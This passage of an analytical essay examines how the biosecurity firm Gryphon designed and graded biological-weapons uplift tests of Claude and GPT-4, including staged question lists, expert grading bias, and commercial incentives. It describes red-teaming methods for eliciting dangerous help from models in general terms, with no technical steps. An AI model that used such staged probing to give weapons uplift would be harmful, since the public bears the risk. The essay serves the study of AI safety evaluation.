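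Dividing the problem into stages was also common in weapons policy. OpenAI took its definition of proliferation from NATO, which covers attempts to "develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport or transfer" such weapons and the means of delivering them. Gryphon's seven subjects are more detailed than NATO's list but follow the same general order, as do the five stages in the later OpenAI study.

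Some features of the testing could also have come from Anthropic, which helped define the threat models. Anthropic expected an attacker to need many accurate pieces of information, so it would probably have wanted questions about every stage, whoever wrote them. It also wanted automated tests it could rerun on later models, which is reason enough to use a fixed list of questions.

Gryphon later built a staged test for OpenAI, which is evidence that it could use this approach without Anthropic. But its specialists had already worked with Anthropic by then and could have learned the approach there, so the OpenAI study does not show where Gryphon first got the idea.

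OpenAI described its GPT-4 testing as an exploratory process in which testers began with a hypothesis about the most serious risks and adjusted it as they went. Gryphon instead worked through a fixed list of questions that covered the whole path, and repeated each one. OpenAI also measured how likely GPT-4 was to produce forbidden content, but its examples were hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice. Gryphon's background probably mattered most in choosing the questions. A security specialist could have divided the path into stages, but would have struggled to write several dozen good technical questions about them.

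### How the background helped

Few academic biologists could have covered the whole path. Casagrande noted that even experienced scientists have no formal training in some of its later stages. A team of only university virologists might have written poor questions about everything except viruses, and would have had trouble marking the answers. Gryphon employed people who knew the laboratory work as well as people who had studied weapons programs and attacks. Casagrande had inspected suspected weapons sites in Iraq.

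The public accounts of the two companies' tests are consistent with this. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks told Gaulkin that GPT-4 did not seem to provide the scientific steps between acquiring material and using it. Casagrande reported that Claude gave useful answers at every stage. The difference might come from the models or from how much each company chose to publish, but one would also expect it if Gryphon's staff knew more about the intermediate steps and questioned Claude harder about them.

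Anthropic wrote that national security communities already had "a wealth of expertise" that could help build threat models, tests and safeguards. It did not name Gryphon or the 2015 assessment, but neither company has come closer to crediting a security background for the testing's design.

Gryphon's history also gave it credibility with officials. In April 2023 Casagrande testified to a House committee about laboratory safety and briefed officials near the White House about chatbots. A software company with the same findings might have had more trouble getting officials to listen, or might have seemed to be promoting its product. The advantage is hard to measure because Anthropic was also briefing the government, and its chief executive testified to the Senate that July.

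The OpenAI study provides firmer evidence that Gryphon brought experience with sensitive research to chatbot testing. Gryphon's own ethics board oversaw the participants' consent. Its staff taught them about the seven kinds of experimental effect covered by the federal policy on dual-use research, meaning research that others could misuse. They also told participants not to discuss the tasks or save their answers, according to OpenAI. Gryphon likely brought similar biosecurity practices to the Claude tests, but no published account describes how it trained the people who worked on those.

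Gryphon's knowledge of biology helped it recognize a good answer, but Anthropic had to teach it the separate skill of getting one from the model.

### How it could have biased the work

People who spend their careers studying biological attacks may see danger where others would not, especially when they grade a model's answers. A specialist can fill in a missing step without noticing, and may call an answer useful even though it would leave a novice stuck. The finding that the models could troubleshoot at a postdoctoral level, for instance, depended on one such specialist.

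The OpenAI study guarded against this with blind marking and a second expert. There is no public account of whether Gryphon took similar precautions when it marked Claude's answers.

OpenAI drew on more than 50 testers from many fields. It acknowledged that its selection "introduces some biases" and had probably affected how the testers interpreted particular risks. If most of Anthropic's experts came from Gryphon, they would have had less varied backgrounds than OpenAI's testers and fewer colleagues likely to disagree with them.

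Kahn's reaction to GPT-4 was much calmer than Casagrande's to the models he tested. "I didn't think it was that scary," she told Gaulkin. Their training may not explain the difference, because she tested a different model for a much shorter time and concentrated on subjects such as disinformation and hacking. Her opinion shows that not all security experts found chatbots alarming, but it is weak evidence about whether Gryphon marked the biology answers too generously.

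Casagrande's remarks are some evidence against the idea that he found an alarming result because he expected one. He told the senators that he was "surprised and dismayed by how capable current LLMs were" at providing critical information about biological weapons. Someone who had expected that result would have had less reason for surprise. He also said that a study a year earlier would probably have found a low risk, so he was at least willing to describe a case in which he would have concluded the opposite.

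This evidence is modest because Casagrande described his earlier expectations after seeing the results, and a warning is more persuasive from someone who says he did not expect to give it. Even if he was sincerely surprised, he could have marked the answers too generously.

Gryphon's record is better evidence. In 2015 the firm found that most of the modifications it studied made little difference to the risk of a pandemic, and its harshest critics complained that it had made the research look too safe. In early 2024 two controlled studies that relied on its staff, one by OpenAI and one by RAND, found no statistically significant benefit from a chatbot. Casagrande co-authored the OpenAI study. A firm determined to exaggerate threats probably would not have produced this record, although OpenAI and RAND had a large part in the analysis and could have restrained Gryphon.

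Gryphon was selling tests, safeguards and policy advice, and demand for all three would grow if customers believed that the danger from language models was near. In her October 2023 pitch, Rush wrote that the government and industry recognized the firm as an expert in these threats. This commercial interest is easier to document than any effect it had.

The same interest affects how one reads Casagrande's candor in December, when he called the lack of large controlled comparisons "a major shortcoming of our work so far." He was right, but his firm could also be hired to run such comparisons. OpenAI published one eight weeks later, with Gryphon's tasks and markers. Stating the limitation was good scientific practice whether or not it also brought in business.

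Commercial pressure can also lead testers to understate risks. John Burden of the University of Cambridge told Gaulkin that internal testing can create pressure to "shove things under the rug." A contractor that depends on an AI company for its next project has some of the same incentive. Gryphon told Anthropic that its product could provide useful information at every stage of making a weapon, which a contractor trying to please its client would probably not say. But Anthropic was presenting itself as a careful company and building a team to do more of this testing, so an alarming result may have been less unwelcome there than elsewhere.

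Anthropic proposed creating new, "impartial" organizations to run national security tests. By October, Gryphon was working for several developers and at least two governments, which made it less dependent on any one client but gave it a stake in the field as a whole. Gryphon or Anthropic could have checked for bias without publishing the rubric by having biologists with no contracts in the field blindly grade the original answers, mixed with answers that other people had found by searching the internet. Neither company has reported doing so.
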